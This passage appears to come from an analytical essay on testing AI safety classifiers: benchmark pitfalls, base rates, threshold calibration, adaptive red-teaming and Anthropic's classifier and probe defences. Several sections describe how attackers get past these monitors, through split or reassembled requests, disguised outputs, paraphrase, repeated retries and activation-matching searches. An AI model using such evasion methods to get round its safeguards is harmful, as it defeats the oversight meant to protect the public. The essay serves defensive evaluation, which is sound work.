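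At that point the user had only narrowed an academic question. Majhi and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is partly due to the fixed template. The test contained no harmless conversations, so it could not show how many students would also be flagged. In a separate test, the researchers trained LightGBM on jailbreaks from some sources and tested it on jailbreaks from others, and it caught only 26% of the attacks.

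CRA-Net also relied partly on wording. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the CRA-Bench templates, the network's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 overall, and to 0.417 for split requests. A variant trained to ignore the kind of attack scored 0.919 on the paraphrased versions. But neither network reliably detected new kinds of attack. For example, when the original CRA-Net was trained on two kinds and tested on the third, its AUROC was 1.000 for wearing down refusals, 0.447 for split requests and 0.000 for collecting facts.

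To get closer to real use, Mishra and colleagues tested the classifiers on the 750 CoSafe attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns:

| AUROC | Synthetic, paraphrased | CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net | 0.829 | 0.919 |

The synthetic results for the two guard models come from a larger version of the benchmark with five kinds of attack, while CRA-Net's comes from the version with three. An operator that looked only at the synthetic results would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3Guard to Llama Guard.

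Despite its score of 0.919, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks at the threshold set on synthetic data. The test also draws all its attacks from one collection and all its harmless conversations from another, so a classifier could score well by recognising the style of each. The figures for Qwen3Guard also conflict. Mishra and colleagues report that catching 90% of the attacks meant flagging every harmless conversation, which is impossible with an AUROC of 0.997.

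### A checklist for judging a test

Four questions help to judge whether a test result for a conversation-level classifier is likely to hold up in use:

1. Do the attacks and the harmless conversations have the same lengths? The simplest check is to calculate the AUROC of the turn count alone, which should be near 0.5. The benchmark that Hu and colleagues assembled includes one source whose attacks all have exactly five turns, so a turn-count baseline would be useful there too. Total tokens deserve the same check, because long replies can also give a group away.

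2. Do the harmless conversations include benign twins? Random small talk is too easy to tell apart from an attack. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that a scam detector flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations but 6.6% of harmless ones that resembled scams, such as a relative asking for money. The second figure represents only 5 of 76 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The twins also need checking for accidental differences, like the famous names in CRA-Bench.

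3. Did people write the attacks? *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a public set of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, who exploit the flow of a conversation in ways that automated single-turn attacks do not. If a model wrote the attacks, it matters which model and how. The detector in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) caught 92.2% of unsafe conversations in one part of its test set and 68.6% in another, where leading models had written the conversations to fit planned scenarios. Attacks from a template should at least appear in paraphrased form, and the test should include kinds of attack that were absent from training.

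4. At which turn did the classifier detect the attack? A second word-frequency classifier that Majhi and colleagues tested, a support vector machine, flagged 96% of the templated attacks. In 71% of the conversations, however, it reacted only to the openly harmful prompt at the fifth turn, so an attacker who stopped at the fourth would have gone unnoticed. Early detection is not always better, since a classifier can also flag too soon, as Pramod and colleagues' monitors often did. A good test therefore marks the turn at which each attack becomes recognisable, and measures false positives on benign twins that stop at the same turn.

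## Setting the threshold

Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of harmful conversations than real traffic does, so a classifier can test well and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags in deployment. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 90 conversations and wrongly flags about 1,000, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

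Statisticians call the share of harmful conversations in the traffic the base rate. If π is the base rate,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Harmful conversations are ten times as common | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

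Perfect recall barely improves precision, because nearly all the errors come from the 999,900 harmless conversations.

A base rate of 100 in a million is realistic for some categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear at the same rate, in about 0.01% of messages, and that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. An operator that counted flags in the example would report 1,090 harmful conversations when there were only 100. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare violations this overestimate depends mainly on the false-positive rate, not on recall. It also reports that most wrongly flagged items in its domain were borderline and few were plainly harmless,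 so a wrong flag may still point a reviewer to something worth reading.

Published tests tend to hide how low a detector's precision can be when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormally behaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions. At the 2% attack rate, changing only the share of difficult harmless sessions moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

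A classifier can also correctly flag harmful text written by someone with no harmful intent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic discovered that its biology classifiers had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. A Claude model later reviewed the roughly 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. No threshold could have detected misuse if nobody on those platforms was attempting it.

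Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. But its accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were benign. If 100 benign prompts pass without a false alarm, the true rate could still be almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 wrong flags in a million benign conversations. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to run about 3,000 benign conversations without a false alarm.

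### Errors over a long conversation

The figures so far assume one decision per conversation, but a classifier that checks every turn has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong flag in n turns is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 2.0% for 20 turns and 9.5% for 100. In a million harmless conversations of 20 turns, about 20,000 would be wrongly flagged, compared with 1,000 if the classifier made one decision per conversation. To bring the rate back to 0.1% per conversation, the operator would need to lower the per-turn rate to about 0.005%.

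A classifier's errors are often not independent, because the kind of text that caused one error is likely to come up again. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that terms like "bomb" and "Nazi party" can trigger false positives in historical or medical discussions. A pupil revising the Second World War will use such terms in many messages. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that toxicity classifiers' false positives on news comments clustered both within and between articles.

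If a classifier wrongly flags 20 turns across 1,000 harmless conversations of 20 turns each, it affects 2% of the conversations when every flag falls in a different one, but only 0.1% when they all fall in the pupil's. Independent errors therefore affect close to the largest possible number of people. Clustered errors affect fewer people but are worse for each of them, since the pupil is blocked on all 20 turns.

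A classifier that rereads the whole conversation probably makes even more closely related errors, because each reading shares most of its text with the last. A similar problem occurs in studies where researchers repeatedly check their data as it comes in. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with 100 such checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate on its own, and 37.6% of the studies produced a false positive. With 100 independent checks, 99.4% would have. Overlap between the checks made false positives much less common, but the rate was still more than seven times that of a single check.

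Errors can also cluster across conversations. After events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. An operator who had set the threshold in a quieter month would have seen more false alarms than expected.

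It is safer to measure false alarms on whole conversations than to multiply up a rate per turn. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do this. The operator collects n harmless conversations and runs the classifier on every turn. If k of the conversations contain at least one false alarm at a given threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

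(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, up to nine may contain a false alarm. With a limit of 0.1%, none may. The operator then picks the most sensitive threshold that passes. This works however the errors cluster within a conversation, as long as future conversations resemble the collected ones. Making each turn's score an accurate probability would not be enough, since, as *E-valuator* (2025) points out, that does not control false alarms over a sequence.

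Schirmer and colleagues tested the method with Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but recall levelled off below 80% because calibration does not separate overlapping scores.

### Scores that leave little to tune

The probability that content with a score of 0.9 is harmful depends on how common harmful content is, though people often read the score as a 90% chance. Suppose the chance is 90% on a test set in which half of the conversations are harmful. The score then has a likelihood ratio of nine, so if only 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the chance falls to about 0.09%.

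Many classifier scores aren't accurate probabilities, even on the test set. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the average gap between a moderator's confidence and how often it was right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, so the model was confidently wrong about much of the harmless content. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested, but their confidence was less reliable. An operator therefore can't carry a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.9 over from one classifier to another, because the same score can mean different things.

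An inaccurate score can still be useful if it ranks content well, because the operator can move the threshold. This is difficult with classifiers that reason before they answer, because their scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, as Ovalle and colleagues found with DeepSeek. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at one end of the range or the other. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

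Operators can adjust such a model through its instructions instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats this as a search for the prompt that passes the most harmless content while its rate of missed attacks is certified to be below a limit. With this method, operators need a new prompt each time they change the strictness, whereas with a graded score they only need to change the threshold.

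### Calibrating on known attacks

Schirmer and colleagues' example starts from a limit on false alarms. *Conf-Guard*, by Kevin Zhang, Dae Yon Hwang and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem of Layer 6 AI, starts from the share of attacks that the operator wants to stop, and finds the threshold that achieves it:

1. After every turn, a scoring function rates how suspicious the conversation looks. (The paper uses low scores for danger, but the method works the same way with the scale reversed.)
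2. The system holds back the newest reply until it has the score. If the score reaches the threshold λ, the user never sees that reply and the conversation ends.
3. To choose λ, the operator collects n attack conversations and marks the first prohibited reply in each. A threshold stops an attack in time if the score reaches it at that reply or earlier.
4. The operator picks the least strict λ that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of the n attacks in time, where γ is the target share.

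The method, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees that the system stops a new attack in time with a probability of at least γ, no matter how good the score is. The new attack must be exchangeable with the collected ones, which means that the order of the conversations doesn't affect their joint probability.

Suppose the operator has 60 attacks and a target of 95%. Since (60 + 1) × 0.95 = 57.95, the threshold must stop 58 of them in time. The operator records the highest score each attack reaches up to its first prohibited reply. Setting λ at the third-lowest of these 60 scores stops 58 attacks and misses two.

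The guarantee depends on a new attack being exchangeable with the other 60, which makes its peak equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined order. The attack gets through only if its peak is below λ, which puts it in one of the lowest three places. The probability of that is 3/61, or 4.9%. If λ were one peak higher, the probability would be 4/61, or 6.6%, which is over the limit.

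By the same argument, a small collection of attacks is not enough for a strict target. With 18 attacks, even a threshold at the lowest peak would let a new attack through with probability 1/19, or 5.3%, so the only way to meet the target is to halt every conversation before the first reply. With 19 attacks, the probability is exactly 5%, so a threshold can meet the target, but only if it stops all 19.

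A guarantee of 95% is an average over all the sets of attacks the operator might have collected. An operator who collects 60 attacks has about a 42% chance of getting a threshold that misses more than 5% of future attacks, and about a 5% chance of getting one that misses more than 10%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter calibration, in which the operator chooses how confident to be that the limit holds. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 5% of future attacks, an operator with 60 attacks would need a threshold that stops all 60.

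The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the system halts. With a purely random score, the system would satisfy the guarantee by halting nearly every conversation, so that number has to be measured in an experiment.

### How Conf-Guard compared with existing guard models

The researchers built most of their test data by having one language model play an attacker and another play the assistant. The attacker had a harmful goal and used one of 13 known multi-turn strategies. Gemini models produced one collection and GPT models another. A third collection combined attacks written by human testers, with replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and harmless conversations from WildChat. Each collection came in two versions, one with a normal assistant and one with an assistant told to comply with the attacker's last request. The assistant refuses less in the second version, which makes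 it easier to see what the guardrail itself stops.

Conf-Guard is a wrapper around an existing classifier. The researchers combined each classifier's score with a measure of how far the newest reply was from the most similar replies in a set of harmless conversations. They tried several ways of combining the two and picked the best on separate data. They then set every threshold so that the guardrail halted 5% of harmless conversations and counted the attacks that still obtained a prohibited reply:

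| Attack success rate at 5% false refusals | Human-written, compliant assistant | Gemini, compliant assistant | GPT, compliant assistant | Human-written, normal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B, newest turn only | 68.5% | 47.6% | 28.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, with history | 69.7% | 73.1% | 59.1% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 87.6% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 56.2% | 21.2% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
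| WildGuard | 62.9% | 13.0% | 3.8% | 34.9% |
| Nemotron, with history | 68.5% | 51.0% | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Conf-Guard | 47.2% | 12.5% | 3.4% | 19.8% |

With the compliant assistant, 56.2% to 87.6% of human-written attacks succeeded against the existing classifiers, and 47.2% succeeded against Conf-Guard. WildGuard stopped nearly all of the GPT attacks but only slightly more than a third of the human-written ones, which is another reason to distrust results from synthetic attacks alone.

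Giving Llama Guard the conversation history made it much worse on the synthetic attacks. On the Gemini set, attack success rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. On human-written attacks with a normal assistant, attack success fell from 40.7% to 37.2%, a difference of three attacks out of 86. This small model probably uses long inputs poorly, like other classifiers that do worse on whole conversations.

Most of the other classifiers in the comparison, and the measure of unusual replies, received only the newest turn. The versions of Conf-Guard that use them depend on earlier turns only through the stopping rule, so they are no better than a turn-level classifier at connecting harmless-looking parts from different turns.

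Conf-Guard's advantage on the human-written set is less certain than it looks in the table. The 47.2% is based on 89 attacks and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10.6 percentage points. The replies in these attacks came from Gemini, while WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so the measure of unusual replies may partly reflect which model wrote the text. On the Gemini and GPT sets with compliant assistants, where this difference is absent, Conf-Guard stopped only one more of the 208 attacks than WildGuard did.

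The 47.2% also corresponds to a formal target of stopping only 44.5% of attacks. A stricter target would halt more harmless conversations. These are the results for WildGuard and for the version of Conf-Guard built on it, again on human-written attacks with the compliant assistant:

| False refusals | Harmless conversations halted per million | Attacks that succeed, WildGuard | Attacks that succeed, Conf-Guard |
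|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 62.9% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 15% | 150,000 | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The test had only 89 harmless conversations, so the 1% row is very rough. Even at a 15% false refusal rate, almost a fifth of the attacks succeeded, so catching 95% of them would have required halting more than 15% of harmless conversations. Conf-Guard no longer outperformed plain WildGuard at a 10% false refusal rate.

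At the earlier base rate of 100 harmful conversations in a million, the 5% setting would stop about 53 attacks and end about 50,000 harmless conversations. Few public services could accept that. A 5% rate makes more sense for a first stage that only passes flagged conversations to a second classifier, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones. About 0.19% of the conversations it passes on would be harmful, 19 times the original base rate. A second stage with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would leave about 90 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. This again assumes independent errors, and the second classifier may well misclassify the same history lessons as the first.

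### When attackers change their methods

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because it applies to whole conversations, not the turns within them. In the researchers' example, a developer repeatedly picks an attacker at random from a fixed pool and has her try her best to jailbreak the model. The conversations are exchangeable even if each attacker changes tactics many times during her conversation.

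The guarantee in the example with 60 attacks assumes that a new attack's peak score is equally likely to take any of 61 places. A new attack method breaks this assumption. If somebody finds a way to phrase requests that keeps the score low, those attacks will land in the lowest three places far more often than 4.9% of the time. A method that always kept the score below λ would succeed every time, even with correct calibration.

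To test this, the researchers calibrated on ten of their 13 strategies and tested on the other three, including Crescendo's gradual escalation. They used the Gemini set with the compliant assistant. The guarantee usually held but sometimes failed, such as when Conf-Guard used Llama Prompt Guard 2 as its classifier. The test attacks differed only fairly mildly from the calibration attacks, since the same model wrote both on the same ten topics. The conversations also existed before the guardrail ran on them, so the attacker couldn't learn from being stopped and try again.

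A related test on AI agents was less encouraging. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrated safeguards for tool calls on three sets of tools and tested them on a fourth, with a 2% limit on the error rate. Safeguards calibrated on the overall error rate stayed within the limit in 12 of 24 conditions. Those calibrated separately for each field of a tool call stayed within it in all 24, so finer calibration may help when conditions change.

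Harmless traffic can also differ from the calibration data. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90% of the attacks in their synthetic benchmark, then ran their detectors on about 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT conversations. CRA-Net flagged 11.6% of them with a threshold set on the original benchmark and 20.0% with one set on the paraphrased version. Their simpler combined score flagged none, unlike with the CoSafe threshold.

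An operator can respond by recalibrating on recent attacks. This doesn't take many attacks, since Conf-Guard's results on the Gemini set were very close whether it was calibrated on 60 or 416. But the threshold will still reflect the old attacks until somebody notices the new method, collects dozens of conversations that use it and marks the prohibited replies.

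## Testing against people who craft content to get through

When a classifier blocks a request, the sender can reword it and try again. A fixed test set doesn't measure this, because it contains attacks collected earlier, often against a different defence, and the tester usually sends each one once. If a classifier stops 995 of 1,000 such attacks, the attack success rate is 0.5%. But a person who finds one of the five that work can use it every day and post it on a forum, and the rate is then close to 100% for everyone who reads the post.

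Retrying raises an attack's success rate even without any skill, which can distort comparisons between attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published study that gave a new attack method 392 attempts at each request and an older method only one. The success rates were 89% for the new method and 31% for the older one, but they aren't comparable, since even a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods scored 88% on the same model.

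Most attackers also learn from what fails. Adaptive testing therefore uses attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attackers, both human and automated, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. It also warns that building a strong defence looks deceptively easy when defences are tested only against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power.

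### What an adaptive test has to specify

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The soundness of an adaptive test depends on what the attackers know, how much they can try, what counts as success and how the testers grade partial success.

Attackers who don't know a classifier exists may waste time on tricks that only work against the assistant's own refusals. Testers therefore often tell them more than a real attacker would know, such as how the system is built and which of their answers have passed so far. If the defence still holds, the result is more convincing.

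The attackers' budget can be measured in queries, hours or money, and "nobody broke it" means little unless that budget is stated. Measuring effort also reveals differences between systems that a pass-or-fail test would rate the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested by December 2025, so all of them would fail such a test. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request.

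It is easy to choose the wrong criterion for a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a public test set listed as prohibited political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. A test that counts any answer as a successful jailbreak would wrongly count answers to those last two.

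The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate that testers can expect to measure is

measured rate = α × (share of real successes the judge recognises) + (1 − α) × (share of failures it counts as successes)

Suppose that half of all attacks actually succeed against each of two systems. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks considerably safer, even though both are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

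A yes-or-no verdict gives a vague paragraph the same score as complete instructions. A graded outcome separates them, for example by comparing each answer with what the same model would write without safeguards. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. SecurityBrief UK reports that it runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability a jailbreak adds.

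AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* adds that developers should first state which threat actors the safeguards are meant to stop. It recommends using third parties to gather or assess the evidence, and repeating the assessment after release because new jailbreaks will appear.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented case of a defence that went through this kind of test. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025. It started from a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry was permitted and purifying restricted chemicals was not. Cisco later used its constitutions to label real conversations, but Anthropic used this one to generate training data:

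1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known types of jailbreak.
4. A model invents further attacks, including multi-turn ones, from descriptions of known techniques.
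5. The developers fine-tune an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text.

When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new data without waiting for people to collect and label examples. The output classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop a reply partway through.

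Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They had ten prohibited questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's answer on a rubric listing the details a useful answer would contain. Participants knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after hearing which answers had passed.

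Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No report answered all ten questions, though nine reports answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all of their reports combined.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous scientific project has many steps. If an attacker, like the best participant, has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. An attacker who can keep retrying failed steps has much better odds.

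Some of the best reports scored well by exploiting the rubric more than by getting past the classifiers. Participants reworded the questions until they were close to harmless, or got very long answers that earned points through volume. The number of successful reports also ranged from four for the hardest question to more than 30 for the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result a great deal. One report seemed to have answered everything, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised a flag. A real attacker could have used that error just as well as a weakness in the classifier.

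The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for it to be deployed. The researchers then built a more usable version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. This version achieved the drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but against synthetic attacks, and the bounty participants never attacked it. When the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' queries against classifiers built with the improved method, fewer succeeded than against the prototype. Sharma and colleagues caution that this result may not be representative, since the queries weren't written to beat the new classifiers.

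Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak. This was presumably a later programme than the one described in the paper.

### Reading the request and the reply together

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Cunningham and colleagues call them reconstruction and output obfuscation. In reconstruction, the attacker scatters a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and has the assistant put it back together, so the request reaches the input classifier only in pieces. In output obfuscation, the assistant disguises its answer, for example with the innocent substitute terms mentioned earlier.

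The exchange classifier in their January 2026 system closes much of this gap. It first checks the request alone, then checks the reply in small batches as the assistant writes it, always together with the request. If the assistant starts to reassemble a scattered question, the classifier's input includes both the pieces and the result. The researchers did no special training for this; they gave their existing input classifier the replies as well.

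It needed more computation, because a fairly large model now had to process every reply. The two-stage cascade described earlier reduced the amount. Its first model uses about a third as much computation as the second and passes on roughly 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses about 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43, of the computation needed to run the second model on all traffic. The first model accounts for 77% of that, so any further saving had to come mainly from the first stage.

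The final system therefore screens traffic with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations. For each token it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher z means the text looks more harmful. The assistant has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

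Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with a polite, harmless paragraph, and a naive method would train the probe to flag politeness. The researchers average the score z over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd word from triggering the probe. They also weight each position in the training loss in proportion to e^z. If one position scores −2 and another scores 3, the first gets less than 1% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with little penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large one.

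When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to an external classifier and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, this kind of combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone, because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. The test set was again fixed, and the researchers chose the weights for the comparison on the same data.

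In a cascade, the external classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low avoids the classifier entirely. The cascade therefore depends heavily on how hard the probe is to fool. Anthropic argues that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. However, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers got past leading activation-based defences. They searched for inputs that would produce a harmful answer while keeping the activations indistinguishable from benign ones. Such searches use gradients, which normally require a copy of the model's weights. Claude's users don't have one, so the probe's protection may depend partly on keeping the weights secret.

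*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic safeguard that reuses the assistant's work, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it replies. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, not success against adaptive attackers. If an attacker disguises a request well enough for Claude to answer it, Claude might also assess the conversation as safe.

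### What the red-teaming counts can support

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems through bounty programmes with eight target questions. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to at least six questions, each with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. The intervals in this table are calculated from their counts:

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
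|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The intervals treat each discovery as a rare, independent event. Testers made two discoveries against the exchange classifier. If the true average were 7.2 discoveries per 226,000 queries, they would find two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.24, they would find two or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 226,000 gives a range of 1.1 to 32.0 per million, which covers nearly all of the older system's interval.

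The reported halving of the rate could easily be luck, although overlapping intervals alone don't prove that the two rates are equal. The two systems had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the rates were equal, its expected share would be 3.7 of the 15, and it would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real halving, the testers would need roughly 2.3 million queries against each system.

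The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled, since all of them read the request and the reply together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their rate were the same as the older system's, a count that low would occur about 4% of the time. Exchange classification therefore probably helps, but the data provide little evidence about which of the three designs is the most robust.

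The true intervals are wider than these calculations suggest, because queries from one person are not independent, and somebody who finds one weakness may quickly find a related one. The conditions also changed between programmes. The older system guarded a different Claude model. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. Better-informed attackers should find more weaknesses, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are, but the new questions could have been harder, which would have the opposite effect.

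Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. They sent 198,000 queries over the 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, so many of them were probably using scripts.

Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifier ran on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. In a million queries, it would have stopped about 500. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate could be lower. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the version of the older system that people attacked in these tests, which refused 0.073%. The clearest improvement is in the computation required, which fell by more than 95%.

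### Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak

The one high-risk vulnerability found in the final system was a universal jailbreak by Cunningham and colleagues' own definition, which is a strategy that works on a majority of target questions. Every high-risk vulnerability in their paper worked on at least six of eight. Their claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system holds under a stricter standard, which requires one strategy to get answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four strategies met that standard against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one met it against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

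Participants also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, in 569,000 queries. However, according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their result doesn't apply directly to the final system, which has a different first stage. But it weakens any inference from the fact that participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system, because they sent about a third as many queries in the same sort of programme.

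In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's statement that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak predates that announcement.

### The capability cost of disguise

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still receive a poor answer, because the assistant has to decode the request, solve the problem and disguise the result at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. Under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised output, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%.

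The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's accuracy above that level, and the other removed about half. The loss matters a great deal for novices, because a laboratory procedure with several wrong steps may be worse than useless and they would not know which steps to distrust.

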